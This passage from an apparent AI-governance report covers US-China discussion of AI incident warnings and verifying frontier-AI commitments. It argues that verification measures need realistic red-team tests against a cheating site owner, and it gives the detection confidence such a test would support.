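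The United States and China have discussed warning each other about AI incidents and sharing ways to test advanced systems. The warning system was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could check each other's commitments and concluded that the methods still need research and testing.

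None of these accounts describes a trial of a combined system against an owner who was trying to cheat. Some tests of single measures did include attempts at deception, such as the training runs disguised to fool power monitors and the red team's altered chip layouts. But the researchers who disguised training runs had to fool only the power monitors, and not a tap, a camera and an inspector as well.

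A realistic exercise would give a red team control of a working site, a budget and several months, and let it choose whether and how to cheat. The verifier's team would not know when the red team was cheating, so honest periods would reveal the false-alarm rate. If the verifier's team caught all 20 of 20 violations, it could be 95% confident that its chance of catching similar ones was at least 86%. An owner with more money, or with a method the red team had not considered, might still evade detection more often.
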